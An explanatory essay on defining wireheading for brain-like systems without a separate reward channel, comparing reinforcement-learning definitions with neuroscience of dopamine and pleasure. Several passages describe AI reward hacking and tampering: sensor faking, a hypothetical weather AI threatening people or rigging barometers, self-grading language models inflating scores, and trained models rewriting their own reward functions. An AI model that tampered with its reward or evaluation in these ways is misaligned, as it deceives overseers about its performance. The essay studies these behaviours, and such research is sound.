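# Defining wireheading for brain-like systems with no separate reward channel

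## What is wireheading, and what is a separate reward channel?

As a provisional definition, an agent wireheads when it raises the signals that reward or train it while bypassing what those signals are supposed to track. The usual example is a laboratory rat pressing a lever to send a pulse of current to its own brain. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the same word for a program that takes control of its own score. Rival definitions exist, but nearly all of them presuppose a reward signal that the agent can take control of.

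A textbook AI agent has a separate reward channel. At every time step it receives a number that its designers call the reward, and anyone who opens the program can find the variable that holds it. A rat has taste buds, blood sugar sensors, and neurons that release dopamine when something turns out better than expected, but no anatomist has found a place where it receives a single number that means only "reward". Machines modeled on brains raise the same problem. Before asking whether such a system can wirehead, we have to decide what would count as its reward.

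Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word "wireheading" to James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats with electrodes implanted in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. The science fiction writer Larry Niven turned the idea into a human addiction in a 1969 novella, where a detective finds a friend dead with a cord running from his head to a wall socket. Reference works often credit that story with the word "wirehead", but the word may have appeared a few years later. The story's opening, reproduced in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* listing, has "a current addict's transformer" instead. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found the word only in a later story, *The Defenseless Dead*, from 1973, but had only browsed the 1969 one, so the date is uncertain. In AI, the earliest discussion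 of the problem that Africa and Ting list is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* of 2001. By then the word was also being used for programs, whose reward is easier to locate than an animal's.

### The textbook agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies learners that improve by trial and error, guided only by a score. A small game in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) introduces most of its vocabulary. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and everything else in the game is the environment. An action is a guess of 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.

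A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its state, which is the situation it is in. With two fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time, while guessing zero or two heads wins a quarter of the time each. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change policy. The coin game hardly has states, since no toss affects the next. Chess has many, and a move matters mostly because of the positions it leads to.

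That last feature makes the problem hard, because the agent has to weigh reward now against reward later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round for good. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 it trails, by 900 to 936. The standard way to fix the exchange rate is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The agent then tries to maximise its expected return:

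return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps off counts for about 0.42, and one that lies a hundred steps off counts for little more than 0.004.

The agent cannot observe its future rewards, so it learns to estimate them. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from each state (or action, or plan). For example, a chess program that is rewarded only at checkmate can use a value function at move twelve to estimate how well the game is going.

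Reward and value are easily confused, but the difference matters for wireheading. If someone doubles the reward an agent gets in a certain state, the agent's value estimate for that state rises to match, and the agent keeps seeking the state for as long as the doubling lasts. If someone doubles only the estimate, the agent also seeks the state at first, but it receives less reward than it expected and learns the estimate back down. A third target is the learning signal that corrects the estimates. In many models this signal is the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. When an experimenter stimulates a brain with electric current, it is often unclear which of these quantities the current has changed.

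### Reward as part of the percept

Legg and Hutter arrive at a separate reward channel by ruling out other ways to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single one. Explaining it in words would demand too much of the agent, and explanation does not work well even with dogs. So they add "an additional communication channel with the simplest possible semantics", which carries a number for how good the agent's present situation is. Animal trainers use treats in much the same way.

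In the formal version, the environment sends the agent a percept at each turn, and every percept has two parts, an observation and a reward. One example has three possible percepts, (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). The agent's history is a string of observations, rewards and actions, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, and the agent is a function that takes the string so far and returns the next action. Because the observation of warmth is separate from its reward, another environment could send (warm, 0.0), and the agent would have to learn to avoid warmth. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, follows the same convention in his lecture slides, where reward is "a special scalar part of the sensation".

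A separate reward channel is an input that carries reward and can be told apart from every other input. Such a channel makes wireheading simple to describe. An agent in a hot room should receive (hot, 0.3), an observation and a reward. If it finds a way to receive (hot, 1.0) while the room stays just as hot, it has wireheaded.

Wireheading is also simple to measure when the reward channel is separate. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on three tasks, including writing one-sentence summaries of news stories. In one version, each model's reward was the grade it gave itself. On the summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. In another version, the models still graded themselves, but the outside measure set the reward. Self-grades on the summaries then exceeded quality by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the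 grade was the reward. So much of the inflation was overconfidence, and the rest came from control over the reward. The experimenters could separate the two effects because they could choose whether the self-grade set the reward, and because they had measurements of both reward and true quality, neither of which anyone has for a rat.

Legg and Hutter (2006) concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment. Humans have that interpretation built in (touching something hot hurts), which suggests that reward belongs inside the agent. But if an agent fully controlled its own reward, the framework would be meaningless, because the perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum reward forever. They add that people cannot easily do this without taking drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. The most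 accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that reads the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. Legg and Hutter made the goal system part of the environment because that was good enough for defining intelligence. It is much less suitable for defining wireheading, because the goal system is the part that a wireheading agent interferes with.

### Three ways to lack a reward channel

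People who say that brains have no separate reward channel can mean at least three things, and the claims differ in strength.

In the mildest sense, having no separate reward channel means that the system computes its reward internally, from its own sensors. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual diagram, in which a critic in the outside world gives the agent rewards, "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals. They redraw it with the critic inside the organism, so that all rewards are internal. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the theory's agent is only the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning. The rest of the animal, including the critic, is part of that component's environment, and the component's "actions" may include releasing a hormone. Following the neuroscientist Wolfram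 Schultz, Barto also distinguishes rewards from reward signals. A drop of juice is a reward, and the firing of certain neurons in response to it is a reward signal.

A reward channel still exists when the critic is inside the agent. If a robot computes its reward from its own battery gauge, an engineer could still locate the channel that carries the reward from the critic to the learner. But moving the critic inside changes the number of places where the reward can be interfered with. One can fool the gauge, alter the calculation or overwrite the result, and a definition of wireheading has to specify which of these it includes. It also has to specify who is interfering. When a rat presses a lever to stimulate its own brain, for example, the whole animal is acting on one of its parts.

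An internal reward also need not resemble the purpose it serves. Singh and colleagues simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no points, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions to see which produced the fittest creatures. The best one penalised thirst, and it beat every function based on hunger alone, even though the fitness score counted only hunger. Functions that made quenched thirst too rewarding did badly. So a gap between reward and purpose does not prove tampering. Some gaps help, and a creature that drinks too much because its reward function gives too much reward for water is pursuing a reward that was badly chosen but is still intact.

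A stronger claim is that reward is distributed, meaning that several signals act as rewards and nothing adds them up. An agent can have several needs without meeting this condition. The artificial agent in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts an episode at 0.5. The program adds the squares of the needs to get a total drive, here 0.75, and rewards the agent for every fall in that total, so the reward is still a single number. If each need instead trained its own part of the agent and the program never computed a total, the agent might raise one of the three signals while the other two fell. The working definition doesn't settle whether that would be wireheading, or partial wireheading, because it refers to "signals" without saying how many an agent must raise or whether some count more than others.

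On the strongest reading of "no separate reward channel", the system contains no quantity that it maximises. An example is a network in which a connection strengthens whenever the two units it joins fire together. The network learns, perhaps usefully, but no part of it scores how things are going. A mathematician might find some function that the network's behaviour happens to increase, much as a ball rolling downhill reduces its height, but that would not show that any component carries the function's value. Without such a component, the agent has nothing to take control of. Wireheading, as defined above, would then not apply, and damage to the network's learning would need another name.

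Some theories that are meant to do away with reward still include it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents the free energy principle, which holds that the brain works to minimise surprise, as an internal alternative to external reward. The better an agent suppresses surprise, the more reward it gets. The agent still has a quantity to minimise, so on this account its reward is internal, not absent.

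Whether an act is wireheading may therefore depend on which of these claims is true of the system. If the reward is internal, people disagree about where legitimate influence on the critic stops. If it is distributed, they also disagree about how much of it an agent has to capture for the act to count as wireheading. If the system maximises nothing, they disagree about whether the term applies at all. Brains plainly compute reward internally and very probably distribute it, but whether they maximise anything is contested.

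### Nine test cases

Any definition of wireheading has to classify real cases, including awkward ones. This list includes the medicine and the sweetener because a definition broad enough to cover every drug user may also cover people who use either one.

1. A rat presses a lever for electric current to its own brain.
2. A mouse presses a lever for light that fires its dopamine neurons, which experimenters have made sensitive to light.
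3. A patient controls an electrode that surgeons have implanted in the patient's brain.
4. A person takes cocaine.
5. A person with Parkinson's disease takes dopamine medication exactly as the doctor prescribed.
6. A person eats artificial sweetener, which tastes like sugar and supplies almost no energy.
7. An artificial agent resets its own needs to zero and collects the reward for relieving them, as Metoyer allowed one to do.
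8. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, plans to edit the code that computes its reward.
9. Somebody writes directly to the global learning signal of a neuromorphic chip, a chip that computes with spiking, neuron-like units.

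## How has wireheading been defined?

Published definitions of wireheading classify some of the nine cases differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short forum post, lists dopamine agonists (drugs that imitate dopamine) as an example of wireheading. Doctors prescribe these drugs for Parkinson's disease, and on most other definitions a patient who takes them is not wireheading, because the drugs serve the patient's health. The definitions differ because some presuppose a reward signal, while others presuppose a measuring system, a goal that somebody had in mind, or a line between the agent and its world.

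### Distorting the reward signal

The definition in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) is the closest to the textbook reinforcement learning agent. The paper's example is a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently intelligent program can modify its sensors to always report 1 instead of playing chess. Everitt and Hutter call this shortcutting the reward sensor.

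Their formal version splits the reward in two. A judge looks at the state of the world, s, and issues an inner reward ř, which equals the true utility of that state. The agent never sees ř. It sees

r = d_s(ř)

where d_s stands for whatever happens to the judge's number on its way to the agent. Normally d_s leaves the number alone. Once the chess program has tampered with its sensor, d_s returns 1 for every input, including the −1 for a lost game. So an agent wireheads when it brings about a state in which the reward it observes has come apart from the reward the judge issued.

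This condition also covers agents that use reward only as evidence of what to value. Suppose the chess program uses reward to learn what its designers want. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to their wanting it not to lose, which would make a loss worth −1, and 1/3 to their wanting it to lose, which would make a loss worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing is worth −1/3 on average, so the program should stay neutral. But it can also lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if the designers wanted a loss, so the program would become certain that they did and would value the outcome at 1. It therefore prefers this plan, which fakes evidence about its own goal.

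Everitt and Hutter treat self-modifying agents separately, in a companion paper. Reward in their framework comes from an outside judge, so an AGI that edits its own reward code is hard to place. They allow that an agent might wirehead by accident or be wireheaded by somebody else, though they expect that self-delusion will usually take deliberate action. They also list as an open question whether their framework captures everything relevant about wireheading. For animals, the main gap is ř, the inner reward. A rat has no outside judge, so a rat that presses a lever for current fits the formula only if someone can say which inner reward the current has replaced.

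Another definition, which doesn't require a reward signal, is that an agent wireheads when it exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from the real world, and a substitute utility, calculated from its own model of the world. A person who moves permanently into a pleasant virtual reality is wireheading by this definition, even though nobody has altered their reward.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, objects that this definition is almost as general as calling every case of Goodhart's law wireheading. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Armstrong accepts that all wireheading is a failure of this sort, since the agent maximises a stand-in for the goal, but many such failures are not wireheading. In schools that teach to the test, for instance, pupils drill skills and memorise facts to raise their scores. Teachers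 would have them do these things anyway, so except in extreme cases the school has not taken control of the measurement.

### Narrow measurement channels

Armstrong bases a narrower definition on an imaginary AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It could also take over the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong counts all of these as clear cases of wireheading. If the AI instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide until the pressure rose everywhere, the result would be terrible for people who wanted better weather. Armstrong calls that a failure of alignment but doesn't think it is wireheading.

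His definition, drawn from these cases, requires a goal, which may be only implicit, and a narrow channel that somebody intended to measure progress towards it. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel stops measuring the goal as a result. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as barometers and even the air just around them are compared with the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide changes the whole atmosphere, and the barometers still measure its pressure correctly.

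Under the utility-gap definition, filling the air with carbon dioxide can instead count as wireheading. Armstrong points out that the AI's model of the world might leave out which gases the air contains. Air full of carbon dioxide would then count as success in that model, so the AI would have exploited a gap between its model and reality.

Armstrong's definition has no sharp boundary, as he shows with the domes. If they grow until they merge into a single dome around the planet, an AI that pumps air into that dome has raised the air pressure, as its designers asked. The AI was wireheading when the domes were small, but no particular size marks the point where it stops. One commenter on the post replied that this isn't a puzzle, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be right as a prediction about AI systems that pursue simple goals to the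 limit, but it doesn't settle whether medium-sized domes would count as wireheading if someone built them.

Narrowness also depends on how rich the agent's world is. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because the game consists of going round and hitting targets. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if a program found a similar loop in the city-building game SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, population and amenities.

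The lever-pressing rat easily passes this test, because the tip of an electrode is tiny compared with anything the rat's rewards might be tracking, such as food, safety or offspring. We can tell this without first locating the rat's reward. The requirement that somebody intended the channel to measure a goal is harder to meet. Armstrong accepts that whether something counts as wireheading depends on whose goal one has in mind, which makes the definition awkward to apply to an animal that nobody designed.

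### Agents that can reach their own parts

In the chess example the judge stands outside the agent, whereas an animal's critic is inside it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start from a theoretical agent called AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and sits entirely outside its environment. They then let the agent's actions reach more and more of its own machinery. This gives six targets for tampering:

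- the reward signal
- the function that computes the reward
- the observations
- the process that turns the world into observations
- the agent's beliefs
- the procedure that updates those beliefs

The targets worth attacking depend on what the reward is based on. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations. If it depends on observations, a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can close its eyes. Basing the reward on beliefs prevents this, because a robot that has closed its eyes has no reason to believe the dirt is gone. But a more sophisticated robot could find and edit the belief in its memory.

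Majha and colleagues tested the first four of these in simulated grid worlds, where the agent could step on a special tile to corrupt one of its own parts. The tile for the reward signal, for example, replaced every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to wirehead, but they wireheaded consistently once the experimenters let them plan far enough ahead.

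To define wireheading formally, Majha and colleagues compare an agent with one whose actions can affect only the outside world. An agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if access to its own parts leads it to behave differently, and any action on those parts counts as wireheading. This definition covers the robot that edits its beliefs, which Everitt and Hutter's formula leaves out because the formula doesn't include beliefs about dirt. But it also covers harmless and even helpful acts. A person who puts on glasses, for example, changes how the world turns into observations and then behaves differently. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition could wrongly include an agent correcting a designer's mistake or improving the way it collects data. They also say that where to draw the line between the state of the world and the agent's observation of it is a difficult modelling choice.

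The same choice causes trouble for Africa and Ting, who define wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. Their formal version singles out "task-focused" actions, which affect observations only by changing the state of the world:

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here O is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The equation holds if, once the new state is known, knowing the action doesn't help predict what the agent will observe. Wireheading means choosing an action that breaks this equation to exploit the observation. The self-grading language models break it because their grades go straight into the reward.

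Everitt and Hutter treat the condition of the sensor as part of the state of the world. If the sensor is part of the state, a chess program that tampers with its sensor changes the state, the observation follows from that state, and the tampering counts as task-focused. Under Africa and Ting's verbal definition, this is still wireheading, but under their equation it is wireheading only if the modeller leaves the sensor out of the state. The modeller would also have to decide whether an animal's taste buds and blood sugar sensors are part of the state.

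### Hacking, gaming and tampering

By the time Armstrong published his definition, Everitt had stopped using the word "wireheading". In a comment under Armstrong's post, he explained that more specific terms are clearer. He uses "reward hacking" for any case in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. Reward gaming exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering modifies that process. He suggested that, in these terms, Armstrong had defined wireheading as tampering with the measurement of a goal.

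Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering into tampering with the function that computes an agent's reward and tampering with the information that function receives. They note that people sometimes use "wireheading" for tampering with the function's code or output, and their examples include rats with electrodes and people who take drugs for pleasure. Their definition doesn't apply easily to rats or people, because it requires someone to say which part of the world is the reward function and what conditions the designer assumed would hold. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning contains neither piece of information, so nobody can tell from that model alone whether an agent has tampered, and even less is labelled in a rat than in the model.

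Metoyer shows the difference between gaming and tampering within a single task. The agent can repeatedly drop a key and grab it again, collecting reward each time for relieving its need to pick things up. Metoyer calls this farming, and it is a form of gaming because the reward process is working as written. Pressing the button that resets all the needs is tampering, which Metoyer equates with wireheading. The button press would not be wireheading under the definition in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which keeps the word for direct interference with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm. The button changes the information that the reward function reads, and the post has a separate category for that.

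Other researchers hardly separate the terms. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list reward gaming and reward tampering among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. They put tampering in the same class as rewriting software tests and choosing a misleading camera angle.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked what the point of the distinction was, since they thought the remedy was always to give the agent a reward function that matches the real goals, or enough reward functions with diminishing weight that abusing any one of them is self-limiting. Another commenter replied that different failures may need different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) supports this reply. Designers can in principle solve gaming by improving the model that assigns rewards, whereas tampering bypasses or changes that model. *AI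 Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed rewards, which designers must revise, from loopholes in the training environment, which they must close, though the two overlap.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials in new environments, and the training was artificial. Gaming the tasks and tampering with the reward function were evidently connected, but retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the tampering.

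The distinction is useful for animals too. If breeders produced a rat whose sense of taste tracked nutrition perfectly, artificial sweetener would no longer fool it, but an electric current delivered to its brain would be as rewarding as before.

### What each definition presupposes

| Definition | Reward signal | Measuring system | Intended goal | Boundary between agent and world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
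| Everitt and Hutter: distorting the observed reward | Yes | Yes, a judge and a sensor | Yes, the true utility | Yes, reward comes from outside |
| Utility gap: exploiting errors in a substitute utility | No | No, but it needs a world-model | Yes, the true utility | Yes, between the world and the agent's model of it |
| Armstrong: manipulating a narrow channel | No | Yes | Yes, possibly implicit | No, the channel can be inside or outside |
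| Majha and colleagues: acting on one's own parts | Yes | Yes | Not in the formal version | Yes |
| Africa and Ting: manipulating the measurement of reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, the task | Yes, between the state and its observation |
| Everitt and colleagues: tampering with the reward process | Yes | Yes, the reward function and its inputs | Yes, the intended task | No, but someone must mark the reward function |
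| *Clarifying wireheading terminology*: interfering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm | Yes | No | No | Yes, around the learning algorithm |
| **What a brain supplies** | Several candidates, none of them marked | Yes, many | None from a designer | A clear one at the skin, an unclear one inside |

Many of a brain's measuring systems are narrow in Armstrong's sense. A taste bud, for example, is far smaller than the body whose nutritional state it helps measure. The other three columns are harder to fill. An animal has no marked reward signal, so someone applying Africa and Ting's definition has to choose among several internal signals. Someone also has to supply the goal, whether from evolution or from the animal's own interests, because an animal has no designer.

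The least obvious problem is where to draw the boundary. The current from an electrode acts on one part of the brain and changes what another part learns. Both parts are inside the skin, so the skin, which seems a natural boundary, doesn't separate them. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an artificial mind with the same structure, in which one module chooses whichever action another module rates most highly. The choosing module could learn to pick actions that inflate its future ratings, or to rewire the module that rates them. The post describes this as "essentially wireheading", although no reward enters the system from outside. To apply the idea to a rat, we would need to know which part of its brain rates actions and which part chooses them.

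Armstrong's definition therefore needs the fewest additions to apply to a brain. It requires a narrow channel and a goal, but no reward signal or boundary. Studying the brain's wiring can identify the channel but not the goal.

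## What plays the part of reward in a brain?

Most of these definitions presuppose a reward, and neuroscience has four main candidates for it: signals of bodily needs such as hunger, brief bursts of the chemical dopamine, learned estimates of value, and the brain activity behind pleasure. In ordinary life they tend to rise and fall together. A hungry person who smells fresh bread expects it to be good, wants it and enjoys eating it. But experiments can separate them, and then it matters which one an electrode or drug is changing.

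### Dopamine and the prediction error

Popular accounts often call dopamine the brain's reward chemical. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys suggest that its bursts are something else.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes how single dopamine neurons in the midbrain behaved while a monkey learned to touch a lever for a drop of fruit juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the juice no longer produced a burst, but the light did. If the juice failed to arrive, firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in between marked the time. Between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded much the same to a morsel of apple as to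 juice, but puffs of air to the hand did not cause the bursts.

The trained monkey was still getting its juice, so the bursts were not a measure of how much juice it received. They fit an equation from a method called temporal difference learning:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value the learner assigned to the situation it was in, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The result is the reward prediction error. Suppose the juice is worth 1, and ignore discounting. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1. When the expected juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These errors match the burst, the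 lack of response and the dip.

The learner uses the error to correct its estimate:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

where α, the learning rate, sets how large a step it takes. Older experiments had already suggested that animals learn from errors and not simply from rewards. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. Food follows the sound every time, but the light has already predicted the food, so there is no error to learn from.

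On this account, dopamine is a learning signal that the brain computes from reward, so something else has to supply r. In the model that Schultz and colleagues propose, dopamine neurons receive information about reward as an input, alongside the predictions. Finding that input in a real brain is harder. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, report that more than 30 brain areas send signals to dopamine neurons. The error signal also appears in several places. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, notes that dopamine neurons broadcast it to the striatum (a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions) and the frontal cortex, and that some neurons in the striatum also carry prediction errors.

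### Bodily needs

The most likely source of r is circuitry an animal is born with. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body's energy, water and temperature, and the brainstem receives signals from the tongue and gut. An animal does not have to learn that sugar is good. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) gave sugar water to mice that had never had it in a laboratory, and the mice licked it eagerly from the first delivery.

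The reward r is more than the relief of a need. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that hunger and thirst work mainly by making food and water more attractive, and only secondarily as discomforts that an animal tries to end. According to *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, tasty food prompts eating even when the body needs little energy, and sometimes its effect is strongest after a full meal. A hunger signal therefore seems to adjust how rewarding food is, rather than being the reward itself.

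The reward r cannot be inferred from the amount of juice either. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* used two gambles that each paid 0.65 ml on average. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The study fed an animal's recorded dopamine responses to the four amounts into a temporal difference model. The model learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which the animal also preferred in its own choices. The dopamine responses evidently reflected the juice's value to the animal rather than its volume.

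The value of food to an animal also depends on the state of its body. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a model in which the prediction error changes with motivation, and its simulations resemble dopamine recordings from animals in different physiological states. But a single error signal doesn't indicate which need an outcome has met. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal that learned only from this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They think other structures probably track what kind of reward has arrived. If so, a brain's reward is at least partly distributed, and raising the dopamine signal would capture only some of it.

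### Learned value

Value estimates are easy to confuse with dopamine bursts because a cue that predicts reward raises both. According to the equation, if an animal already expects a lot of reward before the cue appears, the burst should be smaller even though the cue's value is the same, because the cue is less of an improvement on what the animal expected.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested this with mice in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. The mice first learned that water followed a certain odor 75% of the time. The experimenters then gave some of them extra water without warning, in trials that had previously been blank. Water still followed the odor 75% of the time, but the dopamine response to the odor fell over five sessions. In the model that best fits these results, the value of having smelled the odor stays the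 same while the value of waiting for it rises, so the difference between them shrinks.

The mice also licked less in anticipation of the water. Researchers often use such licking to measure how much an animal values what is coming, but here it changed with the dopamine. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* makes the same point about this kind of experiment and proposes that dopamine bursts directly drive some of the licking, as well as contributing to learning. If so, the fact that an animal licks more when its dopamine is boosted doesn't by itself show that its estimate of value has changed.

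### Liking and wanting

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the motivation to go after it. They use the quotation marks because both words refer to measurable reactions that need not be conscious. In rats, researchers usually measure liking by how the face and tongue move when something sweet enters the mouth, and wanting by how hard a rat works for food and how much it eats.

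*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments in which more dopamine made rats run faster towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it. Blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. But changing dopamine did not reliably change liking reactions in animals or people, which is strong evidence against the old view that dopamine produces pleasure.

Pleasure seems to depend more on opioids in a few very small parts of the brain. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug at many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. In a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. In a spot of similar size further back, it reduced them. Yet injections anywhere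 in that part of the accumbens, even the rear spot, made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual.

These results complicate the usual shorthand, in which opioids produce liking and dopamine produces wanting. The same opioid drug increased both liking and wanting in one place but only wanting in most others, so the effect depends on the injection site as well as the chemical. Berridge describes the circuits for liking as small and fragile and those for wanting as large and robust, and suggests this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

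Liking and wanting correspond only roughly to terms in the prediction-error equation. Liking resembles r, since both are responses to what has just arrived, but a learner can use r without enjoying anything. Wanting resembles V, but in the simple equation V changes only through further experience, whereas hunger can make food more attractive immediately. The claim that an animal wireheads by seizing its own pleasure is therefore different from the claim that it does so by seizing its dopamine, and an electrode experiment might support one but not the other.

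### Rival accounts of dopamine

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the prediction-error account among the most influential ideas in neuroscience but acknowledge that it is controversial. The standard account holds that an animal learns how often reward follows a cue. Jeong and colleagues, who have challenged it most directly, think the animal instead waits for something important to happen and then checks its memory for what came before. If a cue precedes reward more often than chance would predict, the animal treats the cue as a cause. On this view, a dopamine burst marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

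The two accounts make the same predictions about most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. In one test, the mice received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at first, when the drops are a surprise, and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. In another test, the experimenters lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response to the tone should then shrink, because a more distant reward is worth less. The mice quickly adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not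 significantly change.

Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every version of the standard account, because a temporal difference model depends on how it divides time into states, and nobody knows how a mouse does this. Qian and colleagues addressed this point in their odor experiment. For another group of mice, a different odor came before the extra water. These mice received as much water as the group that got the extra water without warning, but they kept licking when they smelled the original odor, and their dopamine response to it fell much less. A temporal difference model reproduced this difference once it included states for the time between trials. The backward-looking model did not reproduce it with any of the roughly 21,000 combinations of settings that Qian and colleagues tried.

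In January 2026, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argued that mice partly treat two odors that both precede water as one, which would protect the original odor when the extra water is announced. In a new experiment, they taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar half the time, then stopped giving sugar after tone A. Some mice heard only tone A during this phase, while others also kept getting sugar after tone B. After a period with no sugar at all, both tones led to sugar again. Mice that had heard only tone A relearned it within a few trials. Those that had kept getting sugar after tone B were as slow as if they had never learned tone A, and 40% of them never relearned it. On the backward-looking account, each reward that arrived without tone A weakened the memory that tone A comes before rewards. When the experimenters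 suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment of those rewards, the memory survived.

Several models based on prediction errors failed to reproduce these results, but the backward-looking model needed an extra assumption to account for the odor experiment, just as the temporal difference model needed extra states. The dispute is still open, and it now extends to the learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice given a tone and sugar about every ten minutes learned the connection in about 9 trials. Mice given them about every minute needed 94, so both groups spent about the same total time in training. Standard models could match this if someone set a higher learning rate for widely spaced rewards, but unlike the backward-looking model, they don't explain why the rate should be higher.

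Other researchers accept that dopamine carries prediction errors but deny that the errors are always about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning which neutral cue followed which. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as in predicting reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts led animals to associate a cue with whatever came next, without making the cue itself valuable.

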